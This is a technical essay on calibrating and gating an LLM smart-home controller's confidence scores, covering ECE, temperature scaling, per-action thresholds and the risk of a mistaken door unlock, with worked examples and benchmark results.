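The "none" option is useful only if the model picks it when it should, and JevK5 often doesn't. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu et al., 2026) tested four open decision models on questions with fifteen ordinary options and a fallback option named "Other". On 450 requests to a virtual assistant, JevK5 chose correctly about 93% of the time when the right answer was an ordinary option, but only 57% to 59% when it was the fallback. Kev, tested at the same size, chose the fallback correctly 93% to 94% of the time, so the weakness isn't inherent in decision models.

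The wording of the fallback also matters. On a set of general questions, JevK5 found the fallback 57.8% of the time when its description listed the categories it covered, but 24.2% of the time when the description said only that it covered whatever the other options didn't. Trail's "none" likewise means only that none of the other options apply.

Xie and colleagues tested JevK5 without any training on homes. Masood and colleagues fine-tuned it on decisions derived from HomeBench requests, with 25,000 each for rooms, devices, operations and arguments. Up to half of the examples in each of the first three groups were refusals, made by labelling the first question that had no suitable answer as "none". For "turn on the living room fan" in a home with no fan, the correct room is "living room" and the correct device is "none".

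This gives the model practice at recognizing a missing room, device or operation. But the earlier choices in every example are correct, and a refusal ends at the first "none", so the fine-tuning includes no examples of what to do after a wrong choice. If Trail selects the living room for a request about a bedroom, the model has to answer the device question in a situation it didn't practise, and its probabilities may be less reliable.

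After training, Masood and colleagues fitted a temperature, a number that divides the logits before the software turns them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The best fit was 1.0, which leaves them unchanged. Masood and colleagues fitted the temperature to individual decisions, while the gate uses the product of three probabilities.

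They then used validation requests to set a single threshold of 0.27 for every operation. They don't say what they were trying to maximize. If it was the share of exactly correct answers, their main measure, a low threshold makes sense because a needless refusal and a wrongly unlocked door lower that measure equally. Acting then scores better on average whenever the proposed call is more likely to be right than a refusal. In the lock example, the call has a probability of 0.513, and all outcomes other than locking or unlocking the door total about 0.23.

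### What the product captures

The first number is the probability that the room is right, the second that the device is right given the room, and the third that the operation is right given both. If each number is accurate, then by the chain rule of probability their product is the probability that the whole path is right.

Because the score is a product, doubt at any level lowers it. Averaging 0.90, 0.95 and 0.60 would give 0.82 and hide the doubt about unlocking, much as averaging over tokens hides doubt in a written call. The product also falls as small doubts accumulate. Three choices with probabilities of 0.65 each give 0.275, which barely passes.

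Adding a fourth choice at 0.65 would reduce the score to 0.18, and Trail would refuse. Part of this drop is justified if the extra question adds another chance of error. But if a builder adds a question about which floor the person means, and the model gives the ground floor 0.95, the unlock score falls from 0.513 to 0.487 even when the room already determines the floor. A perfectly consistent model would assign the room a higher probability once the floor was given, so the product would stay the same. Real models may not be consistent, and every additional question assigns some probability to "none".

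The threshold therefore depends on the number of levels, and Trail sometimes skips some. When a command uses a household's nickname for a device, Trail's memory identifies the device and the model chooses only the operation. With the same doubt about unlocking, the score would then be 0.60 instead of 0.513. A builder who uses such shortcuts should check the threshold for them separately.

Trail can also miss the path with the highest score, because it commits to the best option at each level. Suppose the living room has two lamps and the balcony has one. For a vague command, the model gives the living room 0.50 and the balcony 0.45. It then splits its probability evenly between the two living-room lamps, so each path scores 0.25 and Trail refuses. The balcony path might have scored 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.43, but Trail doesn't score it. Masood and colleagues don't test scoring every path. In the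 four-device home, the software could do this for all nine operations with eight questions, one about rooms, three about devices and four about operations.

### Acting after "none" comes first

When "none" gets the highest probability, Trail continues with the best real option and decides whether to refuse only at the end. Masood and colleagues designed it this way so that one uncertain level wouldn't cause a refusal by itself.

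The room question shows the model the names of the rooms but not the devices in them. For "make it a bit warmer", the model can't tell from the list that the thermostat is in the living room, so a high probability for "none" may mean only that the person didn't name a room.

The same rule can lead to a substitution. Suppose someone says "turn on the bedroom AC". For the room, the model gives "none" a probability of 0.50 and the living room 0.45. It then gives the thermostat 0.90 and its temperature operation 0.95. This action scores 0.45 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.38, so Trail changes the living-room thermostat even though "none" was the most probable answer to the room question.

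Trail keeps the probability of "none" in the calculation. If it removed "none" from the room question and rescaled the other options to add up to 1, the living room would have 0.90 and the final score would be 0.77. Without rescaling, a real option less likely than "none" has a probability below 0.5. If "none" is the most likely option at two levels, the score is below 0.25 and Trail always refuses. If "none" is the most likely option at only one level, Trail can still act, but only if the other two probabilities multiply to more than 0.54.

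A threshold of 0.5 would rule this out, because an action that loses to "none" even once scores below 0.5, but it wouldn't stop the 0.513 unlock. A builder could also add a rule for the lock that refuses whenever "none" comes first at any level.

### Wrong choices from a valid list

Trail's design eliminates invalid calls, which are those with a malformed name or syntax, an absent device or a value out of range. These made up 6 of the 16 wrong answers from the Qwen2.5 models in the four-device home. Trail got six of the seven requests right, including the lock command and the three that required a refusal. Its only error was choosing a large temperature increase for "a bit warmer". Trail can still choose the wrong action from the list, and the path score doesn't always signal the mistake.

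If a command is ambiguous and the model divides its probability evenly between two lamps, the score is 0.5, assuming the model is certain about everything else. With three lamps, it is 0.33. Both are above 0.27, so an even split alone wouldn't make Trail refuse. Trail did refuse "turn off the light" in the four-device home, so other options, most likely "none", must have taken a large share of the probability.

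Equally good options may not receive equal probabilities. Munot gave hosted decision models five identical copies of a correct option, each of which should have received a probability of 0.20. On tool lists, the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities given to the copies averaged 18 percentage points for Jev and 77 to 79 for the models from Liquid AI and OpenAI, which almost always chose the first copy. Two lamps that fit a command equally well could therefore receive very different probabilities just because of their order in the registry.

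Munot didn't test JevK5, but a builder can easily run the check. The software can repeat the question with the options in a different order and treat a changed answer as a sign of doubt. Averaging over several orders is more thorough but requires more passes. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) describes Runoff, a method that uses less compute and gives the same answer for any order as long as the model responds consistently to identical requests.

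The score doesn't account for errors in splitting a request into commands, because it includes no probability from that step. Masood and colleagues don't explain how Trail does the splitting. If Trail treats "lock the front door and turn off the balcony light" as one command, it will make at most one call. It could turn off the light with a score of 0.97 and leave the door unlocked.

Arguments come after the gate, so the score doesn't include uncertainty about them either. The path to the thermostat can score near 1 while the temperature is a guess. If the decision model chooses the value, a builder could multiply that value's probability into the score. If code reads a number from the command, there is no probability to include, and a command with two numbers, such as "dim the balcony light to 50 at 9", needs its own test. The lock has no arguments, so the path score covers the whole decision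 for a single lock command.

### Results the paper doesn't report

The published accuracy figures describe Trail as a whole. Masood and colleagues don't report results without the gate or with any other threshold, and they don't compare the three-step design with a single list of operations. Trail's results on hidden capabilities show that the complete system can decline many requests, but not how much those refusals depend on the threshold of 0.27 rather than on training the model to choose "none".

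The paper reports no separate results for locks. None of the fifteen device types it lists in HomeBench is a lock, and the closest is a garage door. Trail's fine-tuning therefore included no choice between `lock` and `unlock`, so its probabilities for those operations depend on what the model learned elsewhere. The instructions for generating Trek-Robust's twenty new homes suggest a smart lock as one possible unfamiliar device, but the results don't show whether any test command involved one. The only lock command in the paper is the "good night" example.

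Trail calculates every path score before it applies the threshold, so someone could save the scores from one test run and count the wrong actions and needless refusals at any threshold without running the model again. A threshold of zero would show what happens with no gate. Testing the lock would require new commands, including many that mention the front door but don't ask anyone to open it.

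## Calibrating the score and checking it

In the lock example, Trail gave unlocking the door a score of 0.513. The way a model produces its scores doesn't guarantee that about 51% of calls with scores near this are right, so a builder has to check this on labelled commands.

### Calibration error on 200 commands

A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value it takes, the share of right calls equals that value. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average distance from this ideal. A score such as 0.513 may occur only once, so the usual calculation sorts calls into ranges of scores, called bins, and compares each bin's average score with its share of right calls. In words, the formula in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) is:

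```
ECE = the sum over all bins of
      (calls in the bin ÷ all calls)
      × |share right in the bin − average score in the bin|
```

As an invented example, suppose a controller handles 160 lamp commands and 40 lock commands, and its scores take only three values.

| Score | Lamp calls right | Lock calls right | All calls right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 90 of 100 | 0 |
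| 0.7 | 26 of 40 | 4 of 10 | 30 of 50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 26 of 40 | 4 of 10 | 30 of 50 | 0.10 |

Half the calls have a gap of 0 and half have a gap of 0.10, so the ECE is 0.05. For the lock calls alone it is 0.20, and for the lamp calls alone it is 0.075. The combined figure is lower than both because, at a score of 0.9, the lamp calls are right more often than the score implies and the lock calls less often, so the errors cancel. A gate with a threshold of 0.8 would execute 20 lock calls, of which 6 are wrong, although the scores imply only 2 would be.

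Some of any measured error is due to chance. Even if calls scored 0.7 are right 70% of the time, a sample of 50 will often contain 32 or 38 right calls instead of 35. The formula counts both surpluses and shortfalls as error, so even a perfectly calibrated score has an ECE above 0 in a finite sample. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes a different estimator, calculated on held-out data, to avoid this inflation. A simpler remedy is to calculate how much error chance alone would produce and compare the measured error with that.

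For the 200 commands, a perfectly calibrated score would have an average ECE of about 0.04 (the noise floor), so the measured 0.05 is weak evidence of a fault. For the 40 lock commands, the noise floor is about 0.08, and the measured 0.20 is 2.4 times that. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) report the ratio of measured ECE to noise floor for every model and question in *Typedbench*, a test of decision models published in October. The ratio averages 1 for a perfectly calibrated model and can reach about 1.5 by chance. With 500 test items, their noise floors ranged from 0.002 to 0.049 depending on the question, so an ECE of 0.03 could be a serious fault on one question and within the noise on another.

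### Good calibration with no ranking, and the reverse

A controller that scores every call 0.5 and gets half of them right has an ECE of 0, but its score is as useless to a gate as the uniform 0.81 in the earlier example.

Now suppose it gives 0.51 to every right call and 0.49 to every wrong one. A threshold of 0.5 would separate them perfectly, yet the calibration error is 0.49 because each score is that far from the actual accuracy of the calls that received it. The usual calculation can miss this error, depending on the bins. Ten equal bins have an edge at 0.5 and give 0.49, but fifteen equal bins put both scores in the same bin and give 0. Anyone reporting an ECE should therefore state the bins and include the AUROC.

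### Fitting a temperature and testing it

The standard correction is temperature scaling, which Masood and colleagues applied to Trail's model. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularised it after finding that this very simple method was often the most effective one. Dividing every logit by the temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to 1. A builder can fit and test T as follows:

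1. Collect commands with their right answers, including commands the home can't carry out, and save the model's logits for each.
2. Split the commands into two halves at random, keeping rewordings of the same request in the same half.
3. On the first half, find the T that minimises the average negative log-likelihood of the right answers.
4. Apply that T to the second half and calculate the ECE.
5. Simulate perfect calibration on the second half by drawing each call's outcome at random, with its score as the chance of being right. Calculate the ECE, repeat this 200 times and take the average.
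6. Divide the real ECE by that average.

A fitted T above 1 means the model was overconfident, and a fitted T below 1 means it was underconfident. In the earlier lock question, where the model preferred the wrong operation, adjusting T can change the model's confidence in that operation but can't make it prefer the right one.

| Temperature | Unlock | Lock | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
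| 1 (no change) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Unlocking keeps the highest score at every temperature, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number can't change which is largest. Temperature scaling can therefore move a wrong choice's score above or below the gate's threshold, but it can't correct the choice.

Temperature scaling can, however, change how different commands rank by top score. Suppose the model's probabilities are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for one command and 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 for another. The first has the higher top score. At a temperature of 0.5, the top scores become 0.51 and 0.63, so the second command now ranks higher. This can shift the AUROC a little, so the builder should measure it again after the fit.

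The fit fails when the model gets every command in the first half right. A lower temperature T then always looks better, so the best T approaches 0 and pushes every score towards 1. Sharma and colleagues discard such fits. A builder who tests an accurate controller on 20 easy lock commands will probably have this problem, and will need harder commands to get a usable fit.

Fitting a temperature can improve the likelihood and still make calibration worse. In *OmniDecisionBench* (2026), a test of decision models on questions about images, a temperature fitted on development data improved the negative log-likelihood of Jev's newer version 1.14 on the test data but raised its ECE from 0.026 to 0.063. The ECE of the other four models fell. The fit minimises negative log-likelihood, not ECE, so whether calibration improved can only be checked on the second half of the data.

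A model may also come with a preset temperature. Laya, the open model that scores options at marker tokens, uses a temperature of 0.10 for questions with eleven or more options. Sharma and colleagues found that this setting didn't change its top answers and only made its errors confident. At that temperature, the score of 0.60 for unlocking the door would become 0.999.

The builder should run all these checks on the number that the gate compares with its threshold. For Trail, that number is the product, not the individual probabilities. For a written call, it may be a likelihood or a stated confidence, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other.

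### Six decision models and one reworded rule

Sharma and colleagues built TypedBench because most earlier results for decision models came from public data sets that the models might have seen in training. Seven programs generate its test items: support tickets in English, tickets in four other languages, phishing emails, search passages, server logs, requests to check against a company policy, and messages that may be attempts to misuse an assistant. Each program computes the right answer from a stated rule. A small model fine-tuned on separate tickets and emails got every ticket and email question right, so a model can learn to answer those questions.

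The six models are Jev 1.13, two versions of Laya and three sizes of Kev. All of them answered the same items. The main tests used 500 tickets and 500 emails, with each question in a standard wording and several paraphrases. Three questions also had adversarial wordings, written to mislead. One included the claim that most tickets are routine, so 1 is the typical answer.

The hardest question was what priority to give a ticket, from 0 to 4. Under the rule, a ticket gets up to 2 points for the urgency of the problem, 1 if the customer is angry and 1 if the customer has a gold or enterprise account. The accuracy range in the table covers the standard wording and the paraphrases but not the adversarial wordings.

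| Model | Median accuracy on priority | Lowest to highest | T for priority | T for "is this phishing?" | T for type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 87.4% | 70.8% to 94.6% | 0.66 | 0.21 | no usable fit |
| Laya, English version | 34.3% | 22.0% to 37.2% | 5.04 | 1.36 | 0.71 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 38.3% | 34.7% to 41.2% | 0.97 | 2.15 | 0.23 |
| Kev 0.8B | 28.2% | 23.6% to 35.8% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
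| Kev 4B | 44.6% | 38.2% to 52.8% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Kev 9B | 56.5% | 47.6% to 66.0% | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Restating the same rule changed Jev's accuracy by 24 points, more than any other model's in the table, and the adversarial wordings lowered it further. Laya hardly beat the 33.8% accuracy of always choosing the most common priority. Wording mattered much less on questions with an obvious cue. For example, Jev got the urgency of every phishing email right in all the wordings.

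Negating a question could also reduce accuracy. Jev was right 99% of the time when asked whether an email was a phishing attack, but 76% of the time when asked "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" In a home, the builder writes the corresponding question, such as which operation a command refers to. A seemingly harmless edit to it could change both the controller's accuracy and the meaning of its scores, so the builder should freeze the wording before fitting a temperature and repeat the test after every edit.

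For most models and questions, the ECE was well above the noise floor. Jev's was 2.2 times the floor on priority and 4.3 times on phishing. The fitted temperatures show that no single correction would suit all the questions. The English Laya was overconfident about priority and phishing but underconfident about the type of attack. Jev was underconfident on all the main ticket and email questions but overconfident when classifying attempts to misuse an assistant.

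*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* found a different pattern in the same version of Jev. On 20 of 22 public data sets with multiple options, Jev's average top probability exceeded its accuracy. The calibration errors were mostly small, with a combined ECE of 0.028. On single yes/no questions, Jev was slightly underconfident. When it answered many yes/no questions about one text, such as which of 28 emotions a comment expressed, it gave "yes" an average probability of 20.9%, but "yes" was right only 4.1% of the time. A home controller that used a separate yes/no question for each of 30 lamps to work out which one a person meant might overestimate "yes" in the same way. With a single question that has 30 options, the lamps' probabilities must at least add up to 1.

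Jev's confidence scores were miscalibrated, but on every main TypedBench question they were at least as good as any other model's at separating correct answers from errors. A gate could use them if the builder chose the threshold from test results instead of treating the scores as accurate probabilities.

### Missing facts and missing options

Jev's confidence scores ranked errors well on answerable questions but did not reliably identify unanswerable ones. Sharma and colleagues removed the line that gave the customer's account type, so that two neighbouring priority levels fitted a ticket equally well. A calibrated model should split its probability between the two, but Jev still gave its top level an average of 0.89. The three Kev models gave theirs between 0.28 and 0.51. The same ambiguity arises in a home when someone says "turn off the light" and two lamps are on. A model that behaved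 like Jev would often choose one lamp with enough confidence to pass a gate with a threshold of 0.8.

The test also included 54 tickets whose correct category was missing from the options. The table shows how often each model chose "none of the above" when that was an option, and its confidence when it wasn't.

| Model | Chose "none of the above" | Average confidence without that option | Average confidence on answerable tickets |
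|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 56% | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Laya, English version | 100% | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 76% | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Kev 0.8B | 96% | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Kev 4B | 93% | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Kev 9B | 98% | 0.43 | 0.91 |

Jev, by far the most accurate model on the priority rule, was the worst at this. With 54 tickets, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%, but it is clearly below Kev's. A builder who chose a model by its accuracy on supported commands would pick the one most likely to change the thermostat when someone asks for an air conditioner that isn't there.

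### When acting on the probabilities costs more

Software can take the model's top answer, or it can use the model's probabilities to choose the answer with the lowest expected penalty. Sharma and colleagues compared the two methods on ticket priority, with a penalty of 2 for each level too low and 1 for each level too high.

Suppose a ticket belongs at level 2, and an underconfident model gives level 2 a probability of 0.60 and level 3 a probability of 0.40. The expected loss is 0.40 × 2 = 0.80 for choosing level 2 and 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 for choosing level 3, so the software changes the correct answer to level 3. If the model had given probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, the expected losses would have been 0.20 and 0.90, and the software would have kept level 2.

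| Model | Cost per 10,000 decisions, top answer | Cost per 10,000 decisions, lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 1,080 | 2,300 |
| Kev 9B | 4,780 | 7,960 |
| Kev 4B | 8,980 | 5,000 |
| Kev 0.8B | 13,580 | 9,860 |
| Laya, English version | 12,740 | 11,840 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 11,924 | 10,802 |

Using the probabilities more than doubled Jev's cost, and most of the tickets the rule moved had already been right. The rule saved money for the two smaller Kev models, whose top answers were often wrong. Laya's savings could have been due to chance.

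Applying a temperature might recover some of Jev's loss. With the fitted value of 0.66, a split of 0.65 and 0.35 becomes 0.72 and 0.28. The software then no longer moves the ticket, because moving it is worthwhile only if the higher level has a probability above one third.

The phishing test weighted errors more unevenly, counting a missed attack as much as 20 false alarms, so the software flags any email with a probability of attack above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev gave nearly all legitimate emails a higher probability than that, and the software flagged 498 of 500. A strict gate on a door lock would also be too cautious if its scores were underconfident, and would refuse commands that the model had understood.

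Sharma and colleagues also tried passing doubtful answers from Laya to Jev. On the emails, the English Laya alone was right 70.6% of the time. Using Jev's answers for the 34% of questions where Laya's confidence was below 0.7 raised this to 85.8%, compared with 80.4% for replacing the same share at random. But each email came with eight questions, and every email had at least one doubtful answer, so every request still needed a call to Jev. Trail asks about five questions per request, and a builder who sent its doubtful ones to a hosted model could find that few requests stay inside the house.

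### Why calibration may not carry over to new commands

A temperature corrects the average error on the commands used to fit it, and that average depends on the mix of commands. Suppose 100 calls score 0.9. Of these, 70 come from plain commands and 69 are right, while 30 come from slang and 21 are right. In total, 90 calls are right, so the score is perfectly calibrated. In a household that uses slang for 70 commands out of 100, the same model with the same scores would be right about 79% of the time.

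The mix of right answers matters as well as the wording. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the link between confidence and outcomes changes when some answers become more common. In TypedBench, when Sharma and colleagues raised the share of angry customers from 20% to 80%, the English Laya's average probability of anger rose only from 0.14 to 0.36 and its accuracy fell from 92% to 60%. Jev and the larger Kev models followed the change closely. The mix in a home can shift just as much when someone moves out with half the lamps and the remaining residents keep asking for the missing ones.

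Watching for a drop in accuracy is not a reliable way to detect worsening calibration. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Ovadia and colleagues that calibration gets worse on shifted data even where accuracy partly holds up. A controller could therefore work almost as well in a newly furnished house as in the old one while its confidence scores become much less trustworthy.

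*OmniDecisionBench* tested how well a gate's settings transfer by fitting a temperature and a confidence cutoff for each data set on the other data sets, with a target error rate of 5% among accepted answers. On the larger group of multiple-choice data sets, the three decision models came close, with 5.4% to 5.8% of accepted answers wrong. Their error rates were below 2% on charts and printed text, but 10% to 12% on general questions about pictures and questions that needed outside knowledge. On a second group of data sets, the models' error rates were between 6% and 11%.

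These results suggest checking a home system's calibration separately on plain commands, new wording, changed homes and unsupported requests, since an average over all four could hide a failure on one. Including some unfamiliar data when fitting the correction may also help. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that corrections stayed most reliable under shift when the fitting data included a small amount of material unrelated to the task. Nobody seems to have tested this on home commands, but adding a few dozen requests unrelated to the house would take little work.

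### What tool use does to confidence

Studies of agents, models that work through a task in several steps with tools, show that a confidence score can be poorly calibrated and still rank attempts well. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a simple formula to predict an agent's success from the token probabilities at all its steps. On tasks outside its training data, they compared it with a formula trained on those tasks.

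| Trained on | Tested on | ECE | ECE if trained on the test task | AUROC | AUROC if trained on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple factual questions | Questions that combine several facts | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Simple factual questions | Graduate-level science questions | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Multiple-choice exams | Yes/no questions that need reasoning | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
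| Multiple-choice exams | Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

In the last row, the transferred formula ranked successes above failures as well as the formula trained on the exam itself did, but its probabilities were off by 50 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues attribute this error to the change from multiple-choice to open-ended answers. The exam's difficulty may also have contributed, since a formula trained on tasks the agent usually completes would predict too many successes. Either way, a threshold carried over from the old task would have let through far more failures than its builder intended.

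A formula trained on a mixture of seven data sets was better calibrated on a held-out set of assistant tasks than one trained directly on those tasks, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.118 versus 0.142, but it ranked outcomes slightly worse.

The output format also affects confidence. Ye and colleagues found much higher token probabilities in tool calls than in the same models' answers to ordinary questions, so there is no reason to expect a correction fitted on chat answers to work for tool calls.

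The type of tool also affects a model's stated confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to state its confidence with and without tools, and looked at questions it got wrong in every setting. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in its wrong answers was 0.88 without tools, 0.90 with web search and 0.95 after reinforcement learning on search tasks. On competition mathematics, its confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.97 without tools to 0.92 with a tool that ran its code, and to 0.87 after training.

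Xuan and colleagues suggest that failing code produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, which the model treats as support for its answer. On the factual questions, rescaling with a fixed temperature of 1.5 only reduced the trained search model's ECE from 0.528 to 0.500 and left its AUROC at 0.600. Training that also rewarded accurate confidence reduced the ECE to 0.303 and raised the AUROC to 0.699.

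Looking up devices in a registry is more like searching than running code. If someone asks for a bedroom air conditioner and the lookup returns the living-room thermostat, the model may become more confident in the wrong device. A builder can test this by giving the controller the same unsupported requests with and without the lookup and comparing the confidence scores of its calls.

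## Setting a threshold for each action

The minimum calibrated score at which the software acts depends on how much a right action helps, how much harm a wrong one does, and how much the household minds answering a question.

### Act, ask or refuse

Let p be the probability that the proposed call is right, B the value of a right action and C the cost of a wrong one. Acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Doing nothing gains and loses nothing. If the controller can't ask a question, it should act when:

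```
pB − (1 − p)C ≥ 0,   or   p ≥ C ÷ (B + C)
```

The three thresholds that Subramani and colleagues used in their tests of MICE come from this formula, with B = 1.

Now suppose the controller can ask "Do you want me to unlock the front door?" at a penalty of a, and that the answer reliably shows whether the call was right. The household gets B − a if the call was right and loses only a if it was wrong.

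| Choice | Expected value | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | pB − (1 − p)C | p is above 1 − a/C |
| Ask | pB − a | p is between a/B and 1 − a/C |
| Refuse | 0 | p is below a/B |

We measure benefits and harms in units of the burden of asking one question, so a = 1. We assume that a right action has a benefit of B = 5, that acting on the wrong lamp does 4 units of harm, and that wrongly unlocking a door does 1,000.

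| Action | Refuse | Ask | Act at once | Threshold if it couldn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.75 | above 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Unlock | below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.995 |

The option to ask raises both thresholds for acting, because the alternative is now a question, which loses little value, instead of a refusal. For an unlock call with a score of 0.99, the expected value is −5.05 for acting and 3.95 for asking.

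The upper threshold depends only on C/a, the number of needless questions people would accept to avoid one wrong action. B doesn't appear because the household gets a right action either way. A builder can ask the household for this number directly, and most people will find that easier to answer than "What probability should your lock require?"

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured how many reviews it takes to catch an error, using 1,000 requests to a virtual assistant in Portuguese. Jev got 53 of them wrong. Passing the least certain 10% to a person removed 32 of the errors, at about 3 reviews per error. Passing on another 10% took about 6 reviews per error. If each review were a question to the household, the first 10% would be worth reviewing for a lamp, where a wrong action is as bad as 4 questions, but the second would not. Both would be worth reviewing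 for a lock.

Horvitz derived the three bands in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, a program that estimated from an email the probability that its reader wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar. Horvitz pointed out that the thresholds should change with the circumstances. They should rise when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action is then more disruptive, and fall when the user is in a hurry, because inaction is then worse. A home controller could likewise treat a wrong unlock as more harmful at night.

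The assumption that asking settles the matter is optimistic for a voice assistant. Suppose 1% of questions about a wrong unlock get a "yes" because the person misheard or the television answered. Asking about a wrong call then has an expected loss of 11 instead of 1. The upper threshold barely changes, but asking is better than refusing only when p is above 0.73. Trail's unlock call in response to "good night, secure the front door" would move from the asking band to the refusing band, because its score is 0.513.

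### What one threshold for every device implies

Even a threshold picked by feel implies a judgment about costs. If the controller can't ask, Trail's single threshold of 0.27 is right only for actions where the cost of a mistake is 37% of the value of a success. With B = 5, that cost is 1.85, which is less than half the cost assumed here for a lamp and about 1/540 of the cost assumed for unlocking the door.

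A single threshold for all actions, even a high one, will lead to either too many questions about lamps or too many mistaken unlocks. Suppose 1,000 lamp calls and 1,000 unlock calls all have a well-calibrated score of 0.95, so 50 of each are wrong. Suppose also that we assign a loss of 1 to each question, 4 to each wrong lamp call, and 1,000 to each wrong unlock. Asking about all the lamp calls adds a loss of 1,000 to prevent a loss of 200. Asking about all the unlock calls adds the same loss but prevents one of 50,000.

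The threshold should also depend on the operation. Masood and colleagues mention an oven left running unattended as another dangerous result of a wrong action. Turning an oven on by mistake can start a fire, but so can ignoring a request to turn it off. The formulas above treat a refusal as free, which is wrong for such requests. Subramani and colleagues give a more general formula that allows for this. If refusing a right call costs M and the controller can't ask, it should act when:

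```
p ≥ C ÷ (B + M + C)
```

In the earlier example, a person asks for the unlocked front door to be secured, then goes upstairs, where they can't hear a question. If the penalty is 20 for locking the door by mistake and 100 for failing to lock it when asked, and B = 5, the threshold for locking is 20 ÷ 125 = 0.16. With no penalty for failing to lock it, the threshold would be 0.8.

In the earlier example, Trail's path score was 0.513 for unlocking and would have been 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.26 for locking. A gate that checks only the highest-scoring call would reject the unlock and leave the door as it was, while one that compares each operation with its own threshold would reject the unlock and lock the door, as the person wanted. Trail's last question already returns both probabilities, so this needs no extra model run.

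Even a separate error penalty for each operation is a simplification, because, as Subramani and colleagues note, the penalty ideally depends on both the action the person wanted and the one the controller chose. Setting a lamp to 55 instead of 50 hardly matters, but switching off the light on the stairs could cause a fall.

### Scores that can't support a threshold of 0.999

The formulas assume that p is accurate near the threshold. Brom and Weigang tested what happens when it isn't, using the multilingual version of Laya and counting each review by a person as a cost of 1. When a wrong action cost 10, the formula set the threshold at 0.9, and the average cost per request was 0.99, or 0.79 after they corrected the scores with a fitted temperature. When a wrong action cost 100, the threshold was 0.99 and the average cost was 3.04, or 1.28 after the correction. Sending every request to a person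 would have cost 1.00 per request, so at the higher stakes the formula did worse than no automation, even after the correction. In TypedBench's cost results, Jev had the opposite problem, as its underconfident scores led to needless caution.

A hosted model may not return enough digits for a gate to apply a threshold of 0.999. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so a score of 1.00 means only that the probability is at least 0.995. In Brom and Weigang's test, 724 of Jev's 728 answers with a score of 1.00 were right in Portuguese, and 776 of 780 in English, an error rate of about 0.5%, which is five times what the lock allows. If unlock calls had the same error rate, acting on a score of 1.00 would have an expected loss of about 5, compared with 1 for asking, so the controller should ask before every unlock. Multiplying rounded scores increases the rounding error. Three scores of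 1.00 along a path like Trail's could stand for a product as low as 0.985.

Probabilities with more digits are not necessarily more informative. Rafe and Das calculated unrounded probabilities from Gemma-4-31B's likelihoods for 150 possible intents. The model gave its top choice a probability of at least 0.999 for 96% of requests but got only 94% of requests right, so some of those near-certain choices were wrong. A builder who wants a threshold of 0.999 for the lock has to count the model's errors on labelled commands.

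### How many unlocks a test needs

The relevant error rate is the share of accepted unlock calls that are wrong. To measure it, the builder fixes the threshold, runs the controller on held-out commands and counts the unlock calls that pass the gate. The held-out commands are ones that were not used to train the model, fit the temperature or choose the threshold.

If none of them is wrong, the true error rate may still be above zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a rule for surgeons who have not seen a particular complication. After n operations without it, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. A limit of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 operations without the complication.

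| Wrong unlocks in the test | Accepted unlocks needed to show an error rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |

A household that unlocks its door by voice four times a day would need about two years to collect 3,000 unlocks, and would have to start again with a new model. About 300 error-free results would support an upper limit of 1% on the error rate, but that is not low enough. At 1%, the average loss from mistakes would be 10 per unlock, ten times the loss from asking.

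The choice of test commands matters as much as their number. In a home with one door, a test with 3,000 versions of "unlock the front door" can't produce a wrong unlock, however bad the controller is, because an unlock call is always right for those commands. Wrong unlocks come from other commands, such as "secure the front door" or "is the front door unlocked?", so the test has to include these in realistic proportions.

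Because unlock requests are rare, a controller can have high overall accuracy and still handle unlocking very badly. Suppose 100 of 10,000 commands are requests to unlock the door. The gate accepts 80 of those and asks about the other 20. It also accepts unlock calls for 20 of the 9,900 other commands, and the controller handles the remaining 9,880 correctly.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Commands without a wrong action | 9,980 of 10,000 (99.8%) |
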